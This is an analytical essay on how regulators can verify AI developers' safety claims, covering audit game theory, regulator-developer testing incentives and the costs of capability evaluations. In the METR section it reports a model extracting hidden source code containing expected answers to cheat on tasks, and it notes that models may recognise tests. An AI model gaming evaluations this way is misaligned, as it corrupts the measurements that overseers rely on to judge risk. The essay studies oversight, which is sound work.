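Committing to random checks is hard in practice because, as Pollrich (2017) points out in *Mediated audits*, outsiders find it extremely difficult to tell whether an auditor is following a random policy. If a run of claims goes unchecked, the regulator may have broken its promise, or the draw may have selected none of them by chance. One remedy is to give the decision to someone who wants to check. *Delegation as Commitment* (1989) shows, for income tax, that a government can get the full benefit of commitment by handing audit policy to a manager whose pay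 depends on publicly observable totals. Another remedy is to hold the draw in public. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes choosing AI companies' claims for spot audits by lottery, mainly so that a company cannot avoid checks by filing its strongest claims under a less demanding category.

### Why a higher fine may not help

The share of claims that are false, c/(s·B), does not depend on F. If the legislature doubles F to 200, developers are more careful at first. The regulator then finds few false claims and cuts back its checks, and developers become less careful until checking is worthwhile again. That happens when 8% of claims are false, as before, but the frequency of checks has fallen from 60% to 30%.

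Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this for police and speeding drivers. He thought that people who expect a bigger fine to reduce speeding treat the police as a risk that stays the same whatever drivers do. He called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because Crusoe behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

The result doesn't make fines useless. They set the minimum skill. With F at 50 and a detection rate of 0.5, the expected penalty is at most 25, so every developer overstates. Raising F to 100 takes the rate of false claims from 100% to 8%, and only increases beyond that point have no further effect. (What regulators can actually impose is a legal question for later.)

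The result also depends on the regulator gaining nothing from the fine. Avenhaus studied ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. A bigger fine makes inspection more worthwhile for the operator, and the rate of fare-dodging settles at the cost of a check divided by the fine. At that rate, the fines should exactly cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus thought one reason was that habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets.

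*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports in its literature review that laboratory experiments confirm that higher punishments lead to fewer inspections, but that offenders respond to punishments more than the theory predicts. In an exchange published by Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), Bianco objected that Tsebelis's game should be a repeated one, and Ordeshook that two players are too few. Both objections apply to AI. Fines therefore seem to deter somewhat, but less than their size suggests, and a government that raises fines while letting its evaluators' skill decline may gain no extra deterrence.

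### Models in which AI regulators choose whether to verify

Several recent papers apply this kind of reasoning to AI. Most use evolutionary game theory, in which companies, regulators and users copy whichever behaviour has worked well for others like them, rather than calculating an optimal strategy.

In *Both eyes open* (2023), regulators choose between high and low quality. High-quality regulators pay for the tools and talent to evaluate cutting-edge systems, while low-quality ones detect essentially nothing. Higher quality changes what AI companies do only if it raises the detection rate enough, much like the minimum above. But regulators get no reward for the social benefit of changing companies' behavior, so without government incentives they choose low quality, even when high quality would be worth the money to society.

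The model by Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2026), which first appeared in *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), includes users who decide whether to adopt an AI system. If the government rewards regulators that do a good job, some safe development results, as long as the system is not too risky for users. Safe development can also result if users base their trust on how effective the regulator is, as long as regulating well does not cost too much.

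That second route works only if users know how good the regulator is. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models journalists and other commentators who inform users, and who can either pay to investigate or make an uninformed recommendation. In the version where they investigate developers, the regulator has a commitment problem. When a developer is safe and users adopt its product, an effective regulator earns as much as an ineffective one, minus the cost of regulating effectively, which it recovers only by catching an unsafe developer. In the version where commentators investigate regulators, users who follow informed advice don't adopt a product if its regulator is ineffective. Because regulators gain when users adopt AI, an effective regulator can then earn more than an ineffective one without catching any developers.

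These models help explain why a government might end up with a weak regulator, but they offer little guidance on how much expertise to fund. In the model of Balabanova and colleagues, an effective regulator catches every unsafe developer whose product users adopt and an ineffective one catches none, whereas real evaluation teams fall somewhere in between. Regulators in the model also gain when users adopt AI products, as if taxes on AI sales funded them, but a government can fund its evaluators in other ways.

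### How AI developers differ from taxpayers

A 5% audit rate is meaningful for a tax office because it deals with millions of people, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. If they made 20 major releases a year with one crucial claim in each, cutting the rate of false claims from 8% to 5% would reduce the number from 1.6 to one a year on average, too small a change to detect in a year's results. With so few releases, however, a regulator can check all of them, so deterrence depends on whether the detection rate is above the minimum, not on how often the regulator checks.

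Random sampling still makes sense within a release, since each safety claim rests on many experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits of whether a company's staff understand the research that AI systems produce for them. If a quarter of the items would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, assuming auditors recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only half, they need 35 audits for the same chance.

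Developers also come back with new models, which can strengthen or weaken deterrence. A company caught overstating once will face closer scrutiny of its later claims, so F is bigger than the fine. A regulator can also earn a reputation for checking, which partly substitutes for a formal commitment. But trust reduces checking. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models trust as users monitoring a developer less after good experiences, although it treats regulation as part of the payoffs and not as a player. A regulator that relaxed after five honest claims would be easiest to fool on the sixth, when the model is also more capable. Developers, like Munich's fare-dodgers, will also learn what an inspection looks like.

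Deterrence doesn't work on a developer that sincerely believes its false claim. Checks are still valuable because they can find the mistake, and honest mistakes can also solve the commitment problem. If 10% of claims are wrong by accident and the detection rate is 0.5, a check is worth at least 2.5 and costs 2, even if nobody is lying. The regulator then wants to check every claim without having promised to, and checking that often also deters deliberate lies.

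Regulators also make mistakes. If a check wrongly condemns a true claim with probability a, and the developer incurs the full penalty F, honesty becomes less attractive and the condition becomes q·(s − a)·F ≥ g. If a is 0.1, the regulator with a detection rate of 0.5 must check 75% of claims instead of 60%, and the minimum detection rate rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Avenhaus assumes, more mildly, that a false alarm costs the developer less than a real conviction, but his threshold moves in the same direction. So a team that catches more false claims only by being more suspicious may deter no better than before.

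The most serious difference is that some of the harm cannot be undone. This matters because checks can deter lying even if they would catch only a minority of lies. In the example, lying stops being worthwhile once 30% of lies would be caught, so a developer that lied anyway would succeed 70% of the time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds much the same in a model of agreements between states to restrain AI development. At the detection rate where cheating stops being worthwhile, a country that cheats anyway still gets away with it about 68% of the time.

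That is tolerable for unpaid taxes, since the state can collect the money later, but if a false claim lets someone build a biological weapon, a fine on the developer comes too late. A regulator that wanted no more than one false claim in twenty to get through would need q·s to be at least 0.95, whatever the fine. Even if it checked every claim, it would need a detection rate more than three times the minimum for deterrence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets roughly this aim for its highest level of assurance, at which auditors would quickly notice if an assumption behind a key safety claim stopped holding, before significant harm followed. It suggests that the highest stakes may eventually require this level. For claims of that kind, g/F is a poor guide to how much skill is enough, because the regulator needs to limit how many dangerous models it misses.

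## When a regulator's testing displaces the developer's own

A regulator that must not miss dangerous models will want to do a lot of testing itself. A developer that expects the government to find out what its model can do has less reason to find out first, so some of the regulator's testing may replace the developer's instead of adding to it. In the worst case, the government spends more on expertise, but developers cut back their own testing so much that everyone knows less about the models than before.

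### Two parties looking for the same answer

Aghion and Tirole studied this problem between a boss and a subordinate in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). The boss has formal authority, the right to decide. But a boss who hasn't looked into a matter does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate often has the real authority. The subordinate investigates to get its way when the boss is uninformed. A boss who learns more overrules the subordinate more often, so the subordinate puts less effort into investigating.

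To adapt this to AI, suppose a developer learns what matters about its model with probability e, and the regulator learns it independently with probability E. A regulator that knows the answer decides on its own evidence, so the developer's work pays off only when the regulator doesn't know, which has probability 1 − E. If the developer's costs rise with the square of its effort, and a successful search is worth 1 to it, it chooses e to maximise

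(1 − E)·e − e²/2,

which gives e = 1 − E. The chance that at least one of them knows is then

1 − (1 − E)(1 − e) = 1 − E(1 − E).

This is 100% if the regulator does nothing, 75% if the regulator finds the answer half the time, and 100% again only if the regulator always finds it. On these assumptions, the worst evaluation team to fund is one that finds the answer half the time.

The starting figure of 100% overstates the developer's chance of learning the answer. Aghion and Tirole assume that the last step to certainty would take infinite effort, so no party is ever sure to learn it. We can allow for this roughly by letting t be the developer's chance of learning the answer when left alone, so that e = t(1 − E). The table shows the chance that at least one party knows the answer.

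| Regulator's chance of knowing | Developer alone: 100% | Developer alone: 80% | Developer alone: 40% | Developer held to 80% by a duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| 25% | 81% | 70% | 47.5% | 85% |
| 50% | 75% | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| 75% | 81% | 80% | 77.5% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the developer alone would succeed 80% of the time, the regulator has to reach 75% before the two together know as much as the developer would have known alone. When the developer's success rate alone, t, is below 0.5 (40%, for example), every increase in the regulator's skill helps. Displacement is therefore mainly a worry where developers already test well, and a regulator with a small budget should probably start where developers test poorly.

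### What happens when nobody knows

Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that nothing goes ahead if neither party is informed. If a developer may instead release an AI system that nobody has tested, the developer in this model gains nothing from testing, however little the regulator knows, so the regulator's testing has nothing to displace. Real developers test anyway, because they want to fix their systems, sell them and avoid lawsuits. A regulator's testing doesn't remove those motives, so it should displace less of the developer's testing than the simple formula suggests.

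A duty to test removes the displacement. If the regulator accepts only applications that contain the developer's own evidence, the developer benefits from its own testing whatever the regulator knows. Aghion and Tirole explain the difference by comparing their model with models of auditing such as Townsend's, in which everybody knows in advance what counts as misbehaviour, so more checking makes people behave better. A developer that doesn't look for dangerous capabilities breaks a rule only if it has a duty to test, and the regulator can then check for the breach. In the last column of the table, a regulator that finds the answer half the time raises the total from 80% to 90% with the duty, but lowers it to 70% without.

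That column applies only if officials can tell thorough tests from cursory ones. The case for spending on expertise therefore looks quite different depending on whether there is a duty, even if the staff and budget are the same.

Aghion and Tirole also ask when a subordinate would help the boss investigate, for instance by narrowing down where to look. A subordinate whom the boss can overrule helps only if it expects to do better from the boss's informed choice than from its own chance of getting its way. It keeps quiet if their interests are far apart, whereas a subordinate whom the boss cannot overrule shares more. Similarly, a developer might tell AISI, which cannot block a release, about a weak spot that it would hide from a body that could. But this is speculative, since AISI could pass the information to parts of government that do have powers.

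### Who pays for the research and who decides

In drug regulation, the company does the research and the regulator decides whether to approve the drug. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, modelled a company that pays for research continuously and makes the results public as they arrive. It stops when the evidence is good enough for approval, or so bad that more research isn't worth the cost. The company wants approval whether or not the product is good, while the regulator wants to approve only good products and does no research of its own.

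A stricter standard for approval makes the company give up sooner, because approval is harder and more expensive to get. Suppose a product starts with a 50% chance of being safe, the regulator approves it if testing raises that estimate to 80%, and the company gives up if it falls to 20%. The regulator approves half of all products. In 10% of cases it approves an unsafe product, and in another 10% the company abandons a safe one. Now suppose the regulator raises the standard to 90% and the company responds by giving up at 30%. The regulator then approves an unsafe product in about 3% of cases, but the company abandons a safe one in 20%.

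Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements:

- The company can apply only once, and the regulator must say yes or no. The company stops its research as soon as the regulator would barely approve.
- The regulator can keep asking for more evidence. It asks for too much, because the company is paying, and the company often gives up early.
- The regulator commits to a standard before the research starts. It chooses a more lenient one than it would insist on under the second arrangement, in order to keep the company searching.

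The third is better than the second for both sides. If research is free and delay costs nothing, the third is also better than the first, and the regulator ends up fully informed. But if research or delay is expensive enough, the first gives the highest total welfare. The regulator in the model doesn't count the company's research costs or its gain from approval, so it blocks too much.

This last result probably doesn't apply to a claim like Anthropic's CB-2 claim, where the cost of a few more experiments is small compared with the harm from a biological weapon. Delay may be a better argument for the result than cost, since a few months can be a long time in AI. The model also assumes that a company that gives up on testing can't sell the product. An AI developer that can release without approval might give up on testing and release anyway.

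The regulator in the model does no testing, so the model can't be used to work out how large a testing budget should be. It does suggest that officials need enough expertise to set a standard in advance and keep to it. Officials who are merely good at thinking of one more experiment could make things worse, because each extra demand is easy for the regulator to make and may cause the developer to stop. Regulators might also spend money on reducing developers' research costs, for example by providing shared tests or human baselines, since companies continue longer after bad news when research is cheaper.

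### Disclosing to someone who can test

When a regulator can run its own tests, a developer has to decide how much to disclose beforehand. *Testing, Disclosure and Approval* (Bizzotto, Vigier and Rudiger, 2020) studies certifiers who rely partly on applicants' disclosures and partly on their own findings. If a certifier can't commit to how much it will find out, applicants may disclose less. The certifier can even be better off with a more expensive or less accurate test.

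A small example of the same kind shows how this can happen. A developer wants to release a version of its model without the usual safeguards, and everyone thinks there is a 20% chance that it is safe. For the regulator, approving a safe model is worth 100, approving an unsafe one is worth −100, and refusing is worth 0. The regulator's test is right 80% of the time. The developer first designs a study and promises to publish the result, whatever it is.

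Suppose the test costs 20. The regulator uses it only if the study leaves the chance of safety between 40% and 60%. It approves without testing above 60% and refuses below 40%. The developer's best choice is a study that either proves the model unsafe or raises the chance of safety to 60%. The study raises it to 60% a third of the time, and the regulator's average gain is about 7.

Suppose the test costs only 2. The regulator is then willing to use it whenever the chance that the model is safe is between 22% and 78%. The developer would need a study that raised this chance to 78% to get approval without a test, and such a study would succeed only 26% of the time. The developer does better with a token study that usually raises the chance to 22%, just enough to make the regulator run the test. Because the test passes one unsafe model in five, the developer gets approval 30% of the time. At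 22%, the test is worth no more to the regulator than it costs, so the cheaper test wipes out the regulator's earlier gain, leaving it with an average gain of roughly zero.

The regulator can fix this by promising not to test any application if the developer's evidence puts the chance of safety below 30%. The token study then fails to qualify for a test, so the developer chooses the study that can raise the chance of safety to 78%. The regulator's average gain rises to about 14, twice what it was with the expensive test. An earlier version of the paper, *Testing, Disclosure and Approval* (2019), also held that committing to simple testing rules can help where cheaper or more accurate tests would otherwise reduce disclosure. A budget for new testing capacity should therefore come with a rule about who qualifies for testing.

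Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, attribute Bizzotto and colleagues' result to the test's fixed accuracy and fixed fee. If the regulator can choose how much to learn, cheaper information doesn't hurt it when its only options are to approve or refuse, but can when it has more options. In one of their examples, the two sides agree on the direction of the response, but the decision-maker reacts more strongly to news than the other side would like. The better informed the decision-maker could become, the less the other side discloses. AI regulators often have several options, such as restricting a model to vetted users, so a developer that fears an overreaction may also disclose less to a regulator that can learn more on its own.

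Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, assume that disclosure costs money. In one range of costs, cheaper verification leads people to check more often, but the sender stops disclosing anything. The extra checks don't make up for the lost disclosure, and everyone is worse off, including the sender. In other ranges, cheaper verification leads the sender to disclose more. A regulator that reported only how many checks it carried out would look equally successful in both cases.

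Whether a regulator's testing displaces the developer's own seems to depend on whether the developer finds it more costly to disclose or to conceal. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) finds that several parties' disclosures reinforce one another when concealment is costly and displace one another when disclosure is costly. The analysis also covers a single party facing a decision-maker who has another source of information, as a developer does when the regulator runs its own tests. In that case, the decision-maker may want to give up even free information if it is limited and disclosure is costly. Penalties for withholding results should therefore make the regulator's own tests more valuable, while a burdensome reporting format could make them less valuable.

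### When the regulator relies on the firm

A developer's testing can also displace the regulator's. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss gains less from investigating when the subordinate is likely to be informed and the two mostly want the same thing. Suppose a developer knows the answer 90% of the time, and the decision it would choose is worth, on average, 80% as much to the regulator as the regulator's own best choice. The regulator's benefit from investigating is then 28% of what it would be if the developer knew nothing. It is reasonable for the regulator to investigate less in response, but expertise in evaluation takes time to build and fades without use. After several years without testing, the regulator may no longer be able to tell whether the developer still deserves its trust.

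US aviation is the best-known example of a regulator relying heavily on a manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can delegate certification work to the companies it regulates, and from 2009 Boeing ran an internal organisation that approved much of the company's work on the agency's behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX, that organisation had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of just over 40 oversaw it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after one sensor gave a false reading.

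In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation regulators, found that the FAA had too little knowledge of MCAS and too little involvement to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. It also recommended a review of whether the oversight office had enough experienced engineers.

The numbers alone don't prove much, because delegation is supposed to let a few officials oversee many people. It is also unclear whether delegation had eroded the FAA's skill or the office had never had enough of it. Boeing also admitted, in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and better engineers at the agency might have been deceived too. Still, although the FAA had kept the formal authority to refuse the aircraft, in practice Boeing held most of the authority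 over MCAS.

AI regulators could end up in a similar position faster, because their tests go out of date within a year or two. An official who only reads developers' results will soon be judging methods they have never used.

### Keeping both sides at work

The simplest protection against displacement is to put the burden of proof on the developer, so that it can't save money by waiting for the government to do the testing. The regulator's staff can then spend their time on whatever the developer did badly or not at all.

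Suppose a model might have ten dangerous capabilities, the developer has tested for eight, and the regulator has time for five tests. If the regulator picks five of the ten at random, it will on average cover one of the two that the developer didn't test for. If it starts with those two and then repeats three of the developer's eight tests, the developer and regulator will together have covered all ten. Those three tests are 37.5% of the developer's total, the same share of claims that a regulator with a detection rate of 0.8 had to check in the earlier example to make lying unprofitable. This deters lying only if the developer doesn't know in advance which three will be repeated. Repeating tests also gives officials regular practice with current methods, which they wouldn't get from reading reports.

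Some uncertainty about the regulator's standards can also help. *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Mass, 2024) models a regulator with a crude test, such as one that can only pass or fail, who announces how the test will work before the developer decides whether to disclose its evidence. The best test has a pass mark drawn at random from a known range. A developer whose model falls within that range can't be sure of passing, so it shows its evidence. With a fixed pass mark, the regulator would learn more about the developers that stay silent, but more of them would stay silent. The developer knows the range and the odds here, whereas critics complained that CB-2 left its threshold vague.

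If the regulator always runs developers' missing tests for free, developers will learn to leave out the expensive ones, and the regulator's testing will again displace their own. The regulator could instead charge for those tests, or delay its decision until the developer has run them. It would still run its own version of the tests for the capabilities that worry it most.

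## What it costs to verify a claim about an advanced AI model

Testing a claim costs money whether the regulator runs the test or makes the developer run it, and the amount depends on the claim. Checking how well a model solves a fixed set of mathematics problems can cost about $20,000 in computing. Testing whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

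The resources needed to verify a claim include access to the model, computing, people to compare the model with, experts, secure facilities and calendar time. The mix varies a lot between three recent tests. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes a mathematics test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR tests models on long software tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial.

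| | Mathematics problems | Software tasks | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Public or pre-release model | Public or pre-release model, sometimes without safeguards | Models with safety filters off |
| Computing | About $20,000 per model | About 1,000 runs per model | Chatbot use by 77 people |
| Human comparison | None | Paid professionals, timed on most tasks | 76 people with the internet but no AI |
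| Experts | A mathematician to choose the problems | Staff to review suspicious runs | Four organisers and outside advisers |
| Facilities | Isolated software environments | Hosting that keeps no copy of the private tasks | Biosafety level 2 laboratory |
| Time | Up to 72 hours per problem | At least one to two weeks | Eight weeks, plus a long preparation |

Access is the hardest part to price, because evaluators often get it by accepting conditions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the finished model, a version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. Deeper access also takes more time, such as the 11 weeks METR spent at Anthropic.

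Governments can get access that few outsiders could. By May 2026 the US testing centre, then still called CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Developers frequently gave it models with reduced safeguards or none, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. Secure rooms and cleared staff presumably add a good deal to the bill, though governments don't seem to publish how much. (What they can demand by law is a separate matter.)

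### A score on a benchmark

Epoch AI's test has 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and nobody had solved by August 2026. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics. It gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models that Epoch AI tested solved none.

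A computer can check proofs written in the formal language Lean, so marking them costs almost nothing. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom contrast this with First Proof, a project in which 30 expert referees graded 39 solutions written in ordinary prose. The organisers would have to repeat that work for every new AI system. But a model tested in Lean may find a correct argument and then fail to formalise it. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI proof that filled 18 pages of prose and took 1.2 million lines of Lean. A regulator checking a claim that a model can't do something should worry about any test that makes models look weaker than they are.

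The result also depends on how much the tester spends. When Epoch AI tried again with larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra solved five problems instead of two. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 in computing. Astra solved two of the extra problems in only one of three attempts each, so a tester who tried each problem once would probably have concluded that Astra couldn't solve them. If the problems had been steps in building a weapon, a regulator would have had to decide how much a determined group might spend, and then test at that level. Here that decision could change the cost of testing elevenfold.

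Even the basic run was more expensive than planned. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI tracked its spending using an older model's prices, and Astra turned out to cost about twice as much. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate that attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had used $545 to $572. At that rate, the whole run used closer to $37,000 of computing than $20,000. Regulators that test models before release could easily make the same mistake.

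A regulator also has to ask what software the developer used to connect the model to the test, known as a harness. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra's headline score on a set of puzzle environments called ARC-AGI-3 was 99.9% with a harness that other developers couldn't use. With the benchmark's neutral harness, it scored 62.7%. Neither score is false, but an official who re-ran the test exactly as OpenAI had described it would have confirmed the 99.9% without learning about the lower score.

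*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the price of running a benchmark on the best model of the moment rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year, because newer models are bigger and do far more reasoning per question. It is therefore getting cheaper to check whether a small company has caught up with last year's leaders, but more expensive to check the leaders themselves. At these rates, a test that costs $20,000 on this year's best model could cost $60,000 to $360,000 on next year's. The estimates rest on three benchmarks and a small number of record-setting models, so they are a rough guide, but a flat budget would buy fewer tests of the newest models every year.

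### Work that would take a person days

Suppose a developer claims its model can't carry out a long project by itself, such as a cyberattack or a piece of AI research. To check this, an evaluator needs tasks of known difficulty. METR measures difficulty by how long skilled people take to finish a task, and reports a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

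METR first uses a small set of practice tasks to find which tools and settings help a model perform best. It then runs the model six times on each of the real tasks. In theory this takes about a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to check the runs for cheating.

Cheating can ruin the measurement. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. More computing would not have fixed that, because somebody had to decide what counted as cheating and whether a model that cheated could have done the task honestly.

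The data on how long people take is weaker than the computing. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Its figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains why such estimates deserve suspicion. The contributor had designed a task that nobody METR timed had finished, so the estimate relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if that number was higher, though the contributor says their own report was honest. The same post argues that the measured times are probably too low, since people could drop tasks that were going badly and mostly had to stop after eight hours. These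 errors point in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Timing people on tasks becomes more expensive as models improve, because the tasks get longer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information in reporting that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. At $100 an hour, timing three people on each of 30 week-long tasks would cost METR $360,000. A year later, the equivalent test would cost $3.6 million, and each person would need ten weeks to finish a task. The delay may be a bigger problem than the money, because the developer could well have released another model by then.

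Hacking tests also need a realistic network for the model to attack, and walls around it that hold.

### Whether a model helps someone make a virus

Claims about what people can do with a model's help are the most expensive to check, because evaluators have to watch people try. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the best AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless stand-ins, and the staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

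Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. A later analysis that pooled the tasks put the benefit of AI at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI hindered participants.

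This is weak evidence that AI was no help. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. The organisers had planned for a 90% chance, but they had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group would finish. With so few finishing, they would have needed roughly 800 or 900 participants to reach 90%.

More capable models were available by the time the results appeared. The trial began in June 2025 with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and others of that generation, and Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about three times that of Opus 4. METR's measurement covered software tasks, but it would be surprising if the models' ability to help with biology had not improved too.

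In a post published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers compared its $1.9 million cost with that of two written biology tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (an estimated $0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million), and concluded that skilled staff are scarcer than money. The organiser also described most of the trial's cost as fixed, because adding another model for the same participants to use is straightforward. That is true for testing whether AI in general helps, but testing whether the new model helps more than the old ones would require a new group of participants, and the trial cost about $12,400 per participant.

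Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a trial of this kind can't be run before release. The organiser therefore proposes using the cheap tests for each release and running a trial about every six months to check whether those tests still predict anything. This works if the developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, as it can when customers use the model through the company's own servers, but not if anyone can download the model and keep it.

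Even this trial wouldn't settle Anthropic's CB-2 claim, which is about expert teams designing new weapons rather than beginners following known methods. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when the task is original research. According to the post, trials with expert teams would probably be substantially harder to run.

### How long a test stays useful

Evaluators build a test once and then run it on every model, and building it is often the larger cost. Epoch AI says its main expense for one collection of unsolved mathematics problems is paying mathematicians to write the problems and the programs that check solutions. If a test costs $400,000 to build and $20,000 to run on each model, it costs $60,000 per model if it stays useful for ten models and $220,000 per model if it stays useful for only two. How long a test stays useful can therefore matter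 more than how much each run costs.

Tests of advanced AI models expire quickly. METR doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026, and by 8 May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by 29 October, less than two months after the launch. OpenAI supplied many of the solutions in a single release of over 700 proofs. Later models may learn published solutions in training, so Epoch AI plans to leave those problems out when it compares models. This is a reasonable fix, but it means a developer can use up part of a test by publishing solutions, even if it never takes the test.

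In biology, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. While models did badly on such questions, their low scores were decent evidence that they were not dangerous. But a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since the participants in the trial got little measurable benefit from o3 and similar models. Once models score well on the cheap test, a regulator therefore needs the expensive trial.

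Updating a test can also change its results. In January METR added 73 tasks to its test, removed 15 and changed 53. GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. A law with a threshold set in hours of work would have covered some models only because METR had updated its tasks.

Even a fresh test proves less when models can recognise it.

Evaluators can share some of the fixed costs. AISI built Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. METR switched to it from its own system, and Epoch AI built the Erdős test on it. This looks like an unusually good use of public money, since one government paid for software that other evaluators would otherwise have had to write and maintain.

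### Whether AI is making verification cheaper

AI already does some of the verification work. Eighteen of the 68 Erdős problems had no Lean version, so Epoch AI had AI systems write one for each, and a mathematician checked the results. METR uses language models to pick out runs in which a model may have cheated.

The price of AI labour also looks favourable compared with that of human labour. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, compared the cost of models and people on METR's tasks. It found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost had not risen for the longest tasks that each new model could complete half the time. Time horizons grew almost as fast when the analysis capped AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost. The matter isn't settled, because the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of AI work was rising exponentially.

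If Redwood Research is right, testing the newest models will still get more expensive, because finding their limits will require longer tasks. Suppose a week of skilled work costs $4,000 and a model does it for 1/32 of that, or $125. When models can do ten-week tasks, each run will cost $1,250 at the same ratio. A tenfold annual rise would also fall within the range that Gundlach and colleagues found on other tests.

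AI has so far been much less useful for deciding what to test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, includes exercises that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

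AI currently saves evaluators the most on tests where a computer can check the answer, which were already the cheapest. It does little yet to replace the people who invent new tests when old ones stop being useful, or who decide whether a strange result reflects a problem with the model or with the test. These results could change within a year, as many results about AI have.

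## How to calculate whether a regulator spends too little or too much on information

Whether a test is worth its price depends on how it changes the regulator's decisions. A $1.9 million laboratory trial that stopped one dangerous release would be a bargain, but the money would be wasted if the regulator would have made the same decisions without the trial.

The value of information is how much it reduces expected loss, and a regulator should keep spending on it until one more unit is worth only what it costs. *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, by the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson (2011), states this as the general rule for government research and counts delay and the diversion of resources from other work as the main costs.

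Health economists use the method to decide which medical studies to fund. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, distinguish the value of perfect information, which would remove all uncertainty, from the value of a particular study, which removes only some. They admit that few real decisions rely on the method, partly because people find it complex and think it leaves out important uncertainties.

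### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative, and costs are in millions of dollars per model. One model in ten is unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model costs 1,000, and holding back a safe one costs 50. The regulator can buy a test that flags a share s of unsafe models (the detection rate) and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The test costs 1/(1 − s), so a detection rate of 0.5 costs 2, 0.9 costs 10 and 0.99 costs 100.

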